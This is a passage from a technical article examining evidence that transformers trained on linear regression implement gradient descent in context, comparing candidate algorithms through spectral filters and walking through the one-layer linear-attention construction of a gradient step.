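# Evidence that transformers trained on linear regression perform gradient descent in context

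## The regression task and the claim that transformers solve it by gradient descent

In-context learning is the process by which a trained neural network performs a new task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) use a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and ends with "chien"; a large language model continues with "dog". Because the weights stay fixed, any adaptation to the task must happen in the forward pass, the single computation that turns an input into an output.

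That computation is hard to study in a large language model because the training text is uncontrolled and, for most prompts, nobody can write down the best possible answer or list the procedures that would reach it. Linear regression, the fitting of a linear function to data, avoids both problems. In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, only on regression problems. Some of them concluded that the trained networks run gradient descent, the algorithm that ordinarily trains neural networks, inside the forward pass. The strength of the evidence for this depends on what each experiment compared and whether another algorithm would have produced the same measurements.

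### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer receives a sequence of vectors, its tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. An attention layer updates each token by adding information from the others. It multiplies every token $e_i$ by learned matrices to obtain a key $k_i = W_K e_i$, a value $v_i = W_V e_i$ and a query vector $q_i = W_Q e_i$, and then computes

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_l \exp(k_l^\top q_j)},$$

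where $P$ is one more learned matrix. The expression for $a_{ij}$ is the softmax. It turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to one, so the layer adds a weighted average of the values, and the tokens whose keys align best with $q_j$ contribute most. Standard models run several such computations, or heads, in parallel and place a small feed-forward network after each attention layer.

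Linear self-attention drops the softmax and sets $a_{ij} = k_i^\top q_j$, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Each layer adds a sum of products of a key, a query and a value. All three are linear in the tokens, so the sum is a cubic polynomial in the token entries. Without exponentials or division, the layer is simple enough to analyse by hand.

### The task and three ways to solve it

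Each training problem starts with a random weight vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions. The experimenter draws $N$ example inputs $x_i$, labels each with $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and draws one more input, the query, whose label the model must predict. The model is given the pairs and the query but not $w$. For example, in two dimensions, $w = (2, -1)$ gives the input $(1, 0)$ the label 2 and the input $(1, 1)$ the label 1. Those two pairs determine $w$, so the correct answer for the query $(0, 3)$ is $-3$.

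The next sequence uses a new $w$, so remembering the old one wouldn't help the model. Training adjusts the network to reduce its squared error over millions of such sequences. Nobody disputes that this training uses a form of gradient descent. The claim at issue is about what the trained network does with the examples in a single sequence, after its weights are fixed.

Three textbook methods serve as the main points of comparison. Gradient descent starts from a guess for the weight vector and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most steeply lowers the squared error on the examples, $L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$. With step size $\eta$, one step is

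$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

If the weights start at zero, the prediction after one step of gradient descent is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$. Each term multiplies a label, an example input and the query, and one linear attention layer can compute products of this form.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) goes directly to the minimum of the same error. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the example inputs and the vector $y$ holds their labels, it gives

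$$w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

With fewer examples than dimensions the inverse does not exist and many weight vectors fit perfectly; OLS then takes the one with the smallest norm. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the weight vector:

$$w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

Ridge regression is the best predictor when the labels contain Gaussian noise, the true weights are Gaussian, and $\lambda$ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. As the noise variance goes to zero, so does $\lambda$, and ridge regression approaches OLS.

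Gradient descent that starts at zero and runs long enough with a small enough step converges to the ordinary least squares solution. A model whose predictions agree with least squares might therefore have taken many gradient steps or used another method.

### How the claim arose

Garg and colleagues posted their paper in August 2022. They trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, using 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. They drew inputs and weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions and added no noise. The model trained on 64 new problems at each of 500,000 steps, 32 million in all. To speed up training, they began with inputs confined to 5 dimensions and added a dimension every 2,000 steps.

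The trained model came close to least squares. Garg and colleagues scaled the squared error so that a model that always answers zero scores 1. The problems have 20 dimensions, so least squares has no error once there are 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memory of the training problems cannot explain this, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million weight vectors from training would leave an error of about 0.2. When the group trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the model still performed about as well, although the best of those vectors would have left an error of about 0.5.

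Two simpler methods did far worse than the transformer. One averaged the labels of the nearest examples. The other estimated $w$ as the average of the products $y_i x_i$, which is the result of one gradient step from zero with $\eta = 1$. The 12-layer model was therefore not taking a single plain step of that size. A better step size would not match the transformer either, because for Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions with 40 examples, the best single step still leaves an expected error of 21/61, about 0.34. This does not show whether the model takes many steps or more elaborate ones, and Garg and colleagues left identifying the learned algorithm to future work.

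Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues took up that question in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (November 2022). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute one gradient step on one example, using token vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d$. They also proved that such a transformer can update a ridge regression solution to include one more example, using vectors whose length grows as $d^2$. They then trained models of different sizes and compared their predictions with those of standard algorithms. As depth increased, the closest match shifted from a single gradient step, which fit the one-layer model poorly, to OLS for the deepest models.

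Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) made the strongest version of the claim in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which appeared in December 2022. To compare the network's weights directly with a formula, they removed the softmax, left out the feed-forward networks in most experiments, and joined each input and its label into one token. They then wrote down weights with which one layer of this simplified network computes one gradient descent step, and reported that a layer trained from random weights arrived at the same weights up to a change of scale. They also hypothesised more generally that when transformers train on autoregressive tasks, in which a model predicts the next element of a sequence, their in-context learning works by gradient-based optimisation of a loss built from the context. Elsewhere in the paper they were more careful, and expected their findings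 on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Von Oswald and colleagues also called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses "mesa", meaning "below", as the counterpart of "meta". A mesa-optimizer is a model that is itself an optimizer and was trained by another, outer optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. They add that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour, since a bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without running an optimization algorithm.

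On that definition, good predictions cannot show that a transformer is a mesa-optimizer, and comparing weights gives more relevant evidence. One gradient step may not qualify as mesa-optimization, because a layer that computes $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ evaluates a fixed formula. It compares no candidate weight vectors and contains no explicit loss, and von Oswald and colleagues describe the inner loss as implicit. The term "mesa-optimizer" fits better when a network takes several steps, each reducing the error left by the previous one.

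The experiments in these papers differ in ways that affect the conclusions each can support. The table lists the main setups. All three groups drew the true weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution.

| | Garg and colleagues | Akyürek and colleagues | Von Oswald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | GPT-2 type with softmax, 12 layers | Transformer decoder with softmax, up to 16 layers | Mostly linear self-attention alone, one or more layers |
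| Dimension | 20 | Mostly 8 | Mostly 10 |
| Examples | Up to 40 | 40 pairs per sequence | Mostly 10 |
| Inputs | Gaussian | Gaussian | Uniform on (−1, 1) |
| Noise in training labels | None | None, except in one experiment | None |
| Input and label | Separate tokens | Separate tokens | Joined in one token, except in one experiment |

The training objectives also differ in a way the table does not show. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues trained their models to predict the label at every position, so the same network must make predictions from as few as one example and as many as nearly forty. Von Oswald and colleagues scored only the final prediction, always after the same number of examples, so the factor $\eta/N$ in the gradient step is a constant that training can store in the weights. This makes their setting unusually favourable to a match with one fixed gradient step, but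 it also allows an unusually clean test for such a match.

The three groups trained these models only on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute extending the claim to language models trained on text, where they consider the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that transformers perform gradient descent in context can mean that a transformer can represent the algorithm, so that with some choice of weights its forward pass computes a gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues proved this by constructing such weights. But Akyürek and colleagues also constructed weights for ridge regression, and other researchers have since extended such results to the lasso, a form of regression that favours weight vectors with many zeros, as *In-context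 learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) recounts. The proofs therefore do not single out gradient descent, and a transformer might learn any of these algorithms.

A stronger reading is that training produces gradient descent. Only experiments on trained networks can support this, and the answer may vary with depth, architecture and data. Akyürek and colleagues described their proofs as bounds on what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Later papers have not settled on one account. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* summarises the earlier work as finding that the solver is "basically the gradient descent algorithm", except in part of Akyürek and colleagues' work. It calls this natural because attention multiplies its inputs together and gradient descent on a regression problem needs these products. This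 is a reason to think transformers can easily represent gradient descent, and a plausible reason to expect them to learn it, but it does not show what training produced. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives the same reason for the field's interest in gradient descent, but still calls the experimental evidence that training produces it "unclear".

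On the strongest reading, the trained model computes a gradient step and nothing else. To establish this, an experimenter has to rule out modified versions of gradient descent as well as different algorithms. A network could take gradient steps and also rescale its inputs between them, or it could use different step sizes in different directions because its training data made that worthwhile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains how the second could arise. If the training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a rule that compensates for this can converge much faster than plain gradient descent on typical problems. Training that rewards low error would then favour the adapted rule. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

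Even a transformer that exactly matches gradient descent can be described in more than one way. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single gradient step from zero weights is also a case of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts by adding up the example labels, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query. Both descriptions give the same formula, so no measurement on a one-layer network could distinguish them. Experiments can, however, exclude algorithms that give different outputs on the inputs tested.

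## How the candidate algorithms differ on the same data

Two regression algorithms can agree on one set of examples and disagree widely on another. Gradient descent, ridge regression and ordinary least squares each compute a weight vector from the examples and apply it to the query, so comparing the algorithms means comparing these vectors. On noiseless data, simple formulas give the fraction of the true weight vector that each algorithm recovers in each direction.

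### The fraction each algorithm recovers

The true weight vector is $w^*$, and the covariance matrix of the example inputs is $S = X^\top X/N$. An eigenvector of $S$ is a direction that $S$ scales without turning. Its eigenvalue $s$ is the average squared component of the example inputs in that direction. When $s$ is small, the inputs barely vary in that direction, so their labels depend little on the component of $w^*$ along it.

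Without noise, $y = Xw^*$ and therefore $X^\top y/N = Sw^*$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ becomes

$$w_k = w_{k-1} + \eta S(w^* - w_{k-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^* - w_k = (I - \eta S)(w^* - w_{k-1}).$$

Each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by $1-\eta s$. If the weights start at zero, $k$ steps recover the fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^k$ of the true weight. A function that gives the recovered fraction for each eigenvalue is called a spectral filter. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, credit Yao and colleagues (2007) with pointing out that gradient descent stopped early is a spectral filter, as ridge regression is.

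For ridge regression, dividing through by $N$ gives $(S + mI)^{-1}Sw^*$ with $m = \lambda/N$, so the recovered fraction is $s/(s+m)$. OLS recovers the full component wherever $s > 0$ and none of it where $s = 0$, because the minimum-norm solution has no component in a direction orthogonal to every example input.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed another candidate, Iterative Newton. It builds up an approximate inverse $M_k$ of the covariance matrix and multiplies it by $X^\top y/N$ to obtain the weights:

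$$M_0 = aS, \qquad M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k, \qquad w_k = M_kX^\top y/N .$$

If $M_k$ were the exact inverse, $I - M_kS$ would be zero. One iteration squares this remaining error:

$$I - M_{k+1}S = I - 2M_kS + M_kSM_kS = (I - M_kS)^2 .$$

The error starts at $1-as^2$ along each eigenvector, and $k$ squarings raise it to the power $2^k$.

| Algorithm | Fraction of the true weight recovered at eigenvalue $s$ |
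|---|---|
| $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ | $1-(1-\eta s)^k$ |
| Ridge regression with $m=\lambda/N$ | $s/(s+m)$ |
| OLS | 1 if $s>0$, otherwise 0 |
| $k$ iterations of Iterative Newton from $aS$ | $1-(1-as^2)^{2^k}$ |

Gradient descent converges if $\eta$ is below $2/s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For Newton's iteration, *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a range for the starting scale that amounts here to $0<a<2/s_{\max}^2$. Fu and colleagues give the upper end of this range as their choice of $a$. At exactly that value, the error in the strongest direction starts at $-1$. Each iteration squares the error, so it becomes 1 and stays there. Their iterations do converge, so they presumably used a smaller value.

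### A worked example

Suppose $\eta = a = 1$ and $S$ has a strong direction with eigenvalue 1 and a weak direction with eigenvalue 0.1. One gradient step recovers all of the true weight in the strong direction and a tenth of it in the weak direction. Each further step recovers a tenth of what is still missing in the weak direction. Gradient descent therefore needs 22 steps to recover 90% of the true weight in that direction, while iterative Newton needs 8 iterations. If the weak eigenvalue is 0.01, gradient descent needs 230 steps and iterative Newton needs 15 iterations.

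Newton starts slowly. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.1, its starting matrix recovers 1%. After four iterations it has recovered 15%, compared with 34% for four steps of gradient descent. The two methods are about equal after six. Newton then recovers 92% by the eighth iteration, 99.4% by the ninth and 99.997% by the tenth, while gradient descent needs about 22 more steps for each tenfold reduction in error. In general, to reach an error $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. Newton needs on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ iterations, where the $\log\kappa$ term accounts for the slow start.

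A third direction, with eigenvalue 0.01, separates algorithms that look alike in the first two:

| Algorithm | $s=1$ | $s=0.1$ | $s=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gradient step | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 gradient steps | 1 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 22 gradient steps | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 8 Newton iterations | 1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression, $m=1/22$ | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| OLS | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two directions, 22 gradient steps and 8 Newton iterations are hard to tell apart. In the third, gradient descent recovers about eight times as much as Newton's method. Newton's method recovers less there because its starting matrix $aS$ makes the first estimate depend on $s^2$, which exaggerates the differences between eigenvalues.

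This difference comes entirely from the starting point. If Newton's method starts from $aI$ instead of $aS$, its filter after $k$ iterations is $1-(1-as)^{2^k}$, the same as the filter of $2^k$ gradient steps of size $a$. Five Newton iterations, for example, then give the same weights as 32 gradient steps. The two methods would differ only in how much progress they make per iteration, so no test of predictions at a single stage could separate them.

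The step counts also hold only if every gradient step has the same size. A trained network could learn a different step size for each layer, and if the eigenvalues are known to be 1 and 0.1, two steps then remove all the error. A step of size 1 removes it in the direction with eigenvalue 1, and a step of size 10 removes it in the direction with eigenvalue 0.1. This fails when the eigenvalues take many values or change from one sequence to the next, because a fixed list of step sizes cannot cancel the error for all of them.

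A model that converges faster than plain gradient descent need not be running Newton's method, because other methods can also be faster. Conjugate gradient, which chooses each direction and step size from the data, needs a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$. Giannou and colleagues describe a family of matrix iterations in which each iteration raises the remaining error to the power $n$. Newton's method is the case $n=2$. For $n=3$, the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 reaches 90% after five iterations. Preconditioned gradient descent can be faster still. With the inverse of $S$ as its preconditioner, it finishes in one step, although computing that inverse then takes most of the computation. GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to their deeper networks, speeds up gradient descent by evening out the eigenvalues between steps.

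### When the candidates coincide

If all the eigenvalues are equal, every filter in the first table has a single value. Each algorithm then returns the true weight vector multiplied by a constant, and a gradient step of size $1/s$ returns it exactly. Measures that depend only on the vector's direction, such as cosine similarity, therefore can't distinguish the algorithms. Only the vector's length can differ, and a well-chosen step size or penalty can adjust it.

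The eigenvalues of $S$ differ even when the inputs come from a distribution with equal variance in all directions, because $S$ describes only the examples in one sequence. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, the non-zero eigenvalues lie roughly between $(1-\sqrt{d/N})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2$, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the largest sequence that Garg and colleagues used, this range is 0.09 to 2.9, a ratio of 34. With 200 examples it would be 0.47 to 1.73, a ratio of 3.7.

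The candidates also differ less when the sequence is very short. The law gives the same ratio of 3.7 for 20 examples in 200 dimensions as for 200 examples in 20 dimensions. With a single example, only one eigenvalue is above zero, and all the algorithms return a multiple of that example's input. The eigenvalues are most spread out when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, so the main setting of von Oswald and colleagues, with ten examples in ten dimensions, is a good one for distinguishing a single gradient step from OLS.

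The iterative methods give the same weights once they converge. Gradient descent that starts at zero adds only multiples of the example inputs to its weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. Newton's weights stay there too, because $M_kX^\top y$ is a weighted sum of powers of $S$ applied to $X^\top y$. With fewer examples than dimensions, the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit in that space, so both methods converge to it, and OLS returns it too.

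For example, suppose the true weights are $(2,-1)$ and the only example is the input $(1,1)$ with label 1. All three methods return $(0.5, 0.5)$ and predict 1.5 for the query $(0,3)$, whose true label is $-3$. If a transformer's predictions match OLS on such data, that rules out methods that would choose a different perfect fit, but it doesn't show how the network found the minimum-norm one. Akyürek and colleagues found that their largest models matched OLS even with fewer than eight examples in eight dimensions.

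### Early stopping resembles ridge regression

Ridge regression and gradient descent stopped before convergence both recover most of the weight in strong directions and little in weak ones. Ali and colleagues studied this resemblance for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. If $t$ is the number of steps times the step size, gradient flow recovers a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of the weight in a direction of strength $s$. They compared this with ridge regression at $m = 1/t$, which recovers $ts/(1+ts)$. Both fractions are close to $ts$ when $ts$ is small and close to 1 when it is large. In between, gradient flow always recovers more, and the difference is largest, about 0.20, at $ts \approx 2.5$.

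Gradient flow and ridge regression also have similar errors. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of gradient flow's weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge solution, at every stopping time and for any example inputs. If the true weights have equal variance in all directions, as in the transformer experiments, and each method uses its best setting, gradient flow's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's.

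Two algorithms with similar errors can still have different weights. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that for any smooth convex loss, with the same matching, the two weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds allow large differences in predictions. In the example above, 22 gradient steps recover 0.90 of the component along the direction with eigenvalue 0.1, while ridge regression with $m=1/22$ recovers 0.69.

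Ali and colleagues also found an exact correspondence. If the step size is below $1/s_{\max}$, $k$ gradient steps give precisely the solution of a least squares problem with a penalty that depends on direction. In the notation used here, the penalty at eigenvalue $s$ is

$$m_k(s) = \frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-k}-1},$$

and substituting it into $s/(s+m)$ gives back $1-(1-\eta s)^k$. Ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty everywhere, while this one is larger in weak directions. After 22 steps of size 1, it is 0.011 at eigenvalue 0.1 and 0.040 at eigenvalue 0.01. An experimenter can therefore tell gradient descent from ridge regression with a single penalty, but not from penalised least squares in general.

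On noiseless data, Akyürek and colleagues' models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression. The reference predictors included one gradient step on all the examples and one pass through the examples one at a time, but not several steps on all the examples. Several such steps would also resemble ridge regression, so the match does not rule out that the models took several steps.

### Noise and the best possible predictor

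Now let the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let each component of the true weights be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The transformer is trained to minimize average squared error. The predictor with the lowest such error, called the Bayes-optimal predictor, is the mean of the label given everything in the sequence.

A calculation along one eigenvector shows why it is ridge regression. There, the OLS estimate equals the true weight plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/(Ns)$, which is large in weak directions. Multiplying the OLS estimate by a fraction $f$ gives an average squared error of

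$$(1-f)^2\tau^2 + f^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{Ns}.$$

The first term is the error from shrinking the true weight, and the second is the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest at $f = s/(s+m)$ with $m = \sigma^2/(N\tau^2)$, which is the ridge filter with penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. As $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, this filter becomes the OLS filter.

With ten examples and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$, the best $m$ is 0.1. For eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, ridge regression then recovers 0.91 and 0.5 of the true weights, and its expected squared errors in the two directions add up to 0.591. For OLS the sum is 1.1. Gradient descent with $\eta = 1$ does best after seven steps, when it recovers 1 and 0.52 of the true weights and its errors add up to 0.601. The noise makes OLS clearly worse than the other two, but early-stopped gradient descent has less than 2% more error than ridge regression, the best possible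 predictor, so comparing errors would hardly distinguish them.

Akyürek and colleagues varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ and compared their transformers' predictions with ridge regression at several penalties. The closest match was always ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. OLS therefore does not describe those models' predictions on noisy data. The match is weaker evidence about the internal procedure, because training pushes any sufficiently flexible network towards the best predictor, whatever steps the network uses to compute it.

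Ridge regression holds this position because the true weights have equal variance in every direction. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the methods without that assumption. They proved that, for a broad class of problems with a bounded ratio of signal to noise, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time has an error at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression. On some problems, however, ridge regression's error shrinks more slowly than gradient descent's as the number of examples grows, even with the best penalty. This happens when the true weights lie mostly in directions where the inputs vary strongly. An experimenter could distinguish the two methods by drawing weights this way, but the early transformer papers all used equal variances.

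### Data and measures that can discriminate

The eigenvalues of $S$ need to be clearly unequal, with more than two distinct values, so that tuning the step size or stopping time cannot make two different filters give nearly the same results. Using about as many examples as dimensions makes the eigenvalues unequal enough, even when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. If the experimenter instead gives the inputs more variance in some directions, those directions should change from sequence to sequence. Otherwise the network can learn a fixed preconditioner that corrects for the unequal variance, and gradient descent with that preconditioner will perform as if the eigenvalues were nearly equal.

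The choice of queries also matters because the algorithms differ most in weak directions. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 again, and equal true weights in both directions, one gradient step misses 90% of the weight in the weak direction, while OLS misses none. If the queries follow the same distribution as the examples, they rarely have large components in that direction, and the mean squared difference between the two methods' predictions is only 7% of the mean squared label. If the queries vary equally in both directions, it is 40%. Cosine similarity can also understate the difference between algorithms. For example, the weight vectors from 22 gradient steps and from ridge regression with $m=1/22$ have a cosine of 0.994.

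With plenty of noiseless examples, every method that runs to convergence returns the true weight vector $w^*$, so the final predictions can't be used to tell the methods apart. The methods can differ when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because many weight vectors then fit the examples perfectly and each method may return a different one. They can also differ when the labels are noisy, because some methods fit the examples perfectly and so fit the noise too.

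None of this distinguishes methods that converge to the same answer, such as gradient descent and Newton's method on noiseless data. To tell those apart, an experimenter needs estimates from each layer of the network and an assumption about how much one layer can compute. With one gradient step of size 1 per layer, twelve layers would recover 72% of the component along the direction with eigenvalue 0.1. A twelve-layer model that recovers 99% is converging faster than that, which could be due to larger or varying steps, several steps per layer, or a different algorithm.

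## The one-step construction and why a single linear attention layer arrives at it

One linear self-attention layer can compute the prediction of one-step gradient descent exactly, and von Oswald and colleagues gave weights that do so. Theorists have since proved that no other weights for such a layer give a lower average error on the regression task. So if a trained layer agrees with a gradient step in the one-layer experiments, training has found the best predictor the layer can compute, but the layer can't implement most of the rival algorithms.

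### The construction, block by block

A transformer has no obvious place to keep the weight vector of a linear model, because it holds only tokens and each layer edits them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore moved the effect of a gradient step from the weights to the labels. If a step changes the weights from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$, the new error on example $i$ is

$$(w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i).$$

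The right-hand side is the error of the old weights on a changed label, so a network can take the step by keeping $w$ fixed and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label.

Each example token joins an input and its label, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. If $w_0$ is the starting weight vector, the construction is

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

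The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the attention weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the inner product $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix erases the input and replaces the label with $w_0^\top x_i - y_i$, the error of the starting weights on example $i$. If $w_0$ is zero, this error is $-y_i$. The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the result by the step size and divides it by the number of examples.

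With $w_0 = 0$, the layer leaves every input as it was and changes the label entry of token $j$ to

$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_j = y_j - w_1^\top x_j, \qquad w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

where $w_1$ is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero. The query token goes through the same update. Its label entry starts at 0 and becomes $-w_1^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is the prediction with the wrong sign, so a final multiplication by $-1$ recovers the prediction. In the example tokens, the new entry is the residual, the part of the label that the step left unexplained. A second layer with the same weights would work on these residuals and so take a second gradient step.

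Take again the two-dimensional example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, labels 2 and 1, and the query $(0,3)$. With $\eta = 1$ and two examples, the layer does the following:

| Token | Before | Inner products with the two example inputs | Change in the label entry | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 and 1 | −(2·1 + 1·1)/2 = −1.5 | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Example 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −(2·1 + 1·2)/2 = −2 | (1, 1, −1) |
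| Query | (0, 3, 0) | 0 and 3 | −(2·0 + 1·3)/2 = −1.5 | (0, 3, −1.5) |

The prediction is 1.5. Computing the step directly gives $w_1 = \frac12[2(1,0) + 1(1,1)] = (1.5, 0.5)$, which also predicts 1.5 for the query. The step lowers the mean squared error on the two examples from 2.5 to 0.625, but the correct answer for the query is $-3$, which OLS would return. No positive step size $\eta$ gives the right sign, because the prediction is $1.5\eta$.

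Von Oswald and colleagues computed keys and values from the example tokens only, so that the query could not act as an extra example. When $w_0$ is zero, this makes no difference, because the query's label entry is 0, which makes its value vector zero. For any other $w_0$, the query's label entry would have to start at $-w_0^\top x_{\text{query}}$, but in the experiments it started at 0.

Many other weights compute the same step. The layer's output depends on its four matrices only through the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and it stays the same if one product is multiplied by a nonzero number and the other is divided by it. The query's prediction also depends only on the last row of $PW_V$ and on the columns of $W_K^\top W_Q$ other than the last. Anyone who compares trained weights with the construction has to allow for these differences.

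The construction also assumes that each input already shares a token with its label, which is not how language models receive text. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one earlier attention layer can join inputs to their labels. If the tokens encode their positions, the layer can attend from each input to the next token and copy the label from it. The researchers then trained a two-layer network on sequences with separate tokens for inputs and labels. It reached the error of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the error dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This is consistent with the first layer copying the label and the second taking the gradient step. The experiment worked only with a softmax in the first layer, a component that the one-layer analysis leaves out.

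### Constructions for the standard architecture

Akyürek and colleagues kept the softmax, the feed-forward networks and the separate tokens. They proved that a single standard layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying entries from one token to a later one, multiplying two matrices held in a token, dividing by a number in that token, and applying a fixed linear map. They then built learning algorithms from these operations.

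Their first algorithm is a gradient step on one example, with the ridge penalty included:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\left[(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda w\right].$$

This takes an inner product, a subtraction and a few multiplications of vectors by numbers. A token never has to hold more than a few vectors of length $d$, so a hidden size of order $d$ is enough.

The second algorithm updates a ridge regression solution. Ridge regression needs the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$, and each new example adds the matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ to what must be inverted. The Sherman–Morrison formula corrects an inverse after such an addition without starting again:

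$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

Starting from $A = \lambda I$ and applying the formula once per example gives the exact ridge solution. The network has to carry a $d \times d$ matrix from one example to the next, so the hidden size grows as $d^2$.

Akyürek and colleagues' theorem covers the first of these updates, which simplifies to

$$w' = \frac{y_i\,x_i}{\lambda + \lVert x_i\rVert^2}.$$

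After one example, the ridge regression solution points in the same direction as a gradient step from zero on that example. The two differ only in step size, which ridge regression adjusts to the length of the input vector. This adjustment requires division, which a linear attention layer cannot perform.

Both constructions process one example at a time, and Akyürek and colleagues note that repeating a step $n$ times takes $n$ times as many layers. Their trained models had at most 16 layers and received 40 examples, so they were too shallow to repeat a multi-layer update for every example. Their deepest models matched OLS, but not by applying the Sherman–Morrison construction to every example. Von Oswald and colleagues made a related criticism, that it is unclear whether training ever finds weights like those in Akyürek and colleagues' gradient descent proof.

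### The best single layer takes one step

The solution that training should find for a single linear attention layer can be derived mathematically. Three papers independently reached similar results at almost the same time: *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023), and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali and colleagues, 2024). Their full proofs are long, but a short calculation gives the main result.

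The layer's prediction depends on the examples only through sums of products of two token entries. These sums are the covariance matrix $S$ of the example inputs, the average squared label, and the vector

$$g = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

which is the direction of the first gradient step from zero. For any choice of weights, the prediction is the sum of a term that contains $S$, a term that contains the average squared label, and a term $g^\top B\,x_{\text{query}}$, where the weights determine the matrix $B$.

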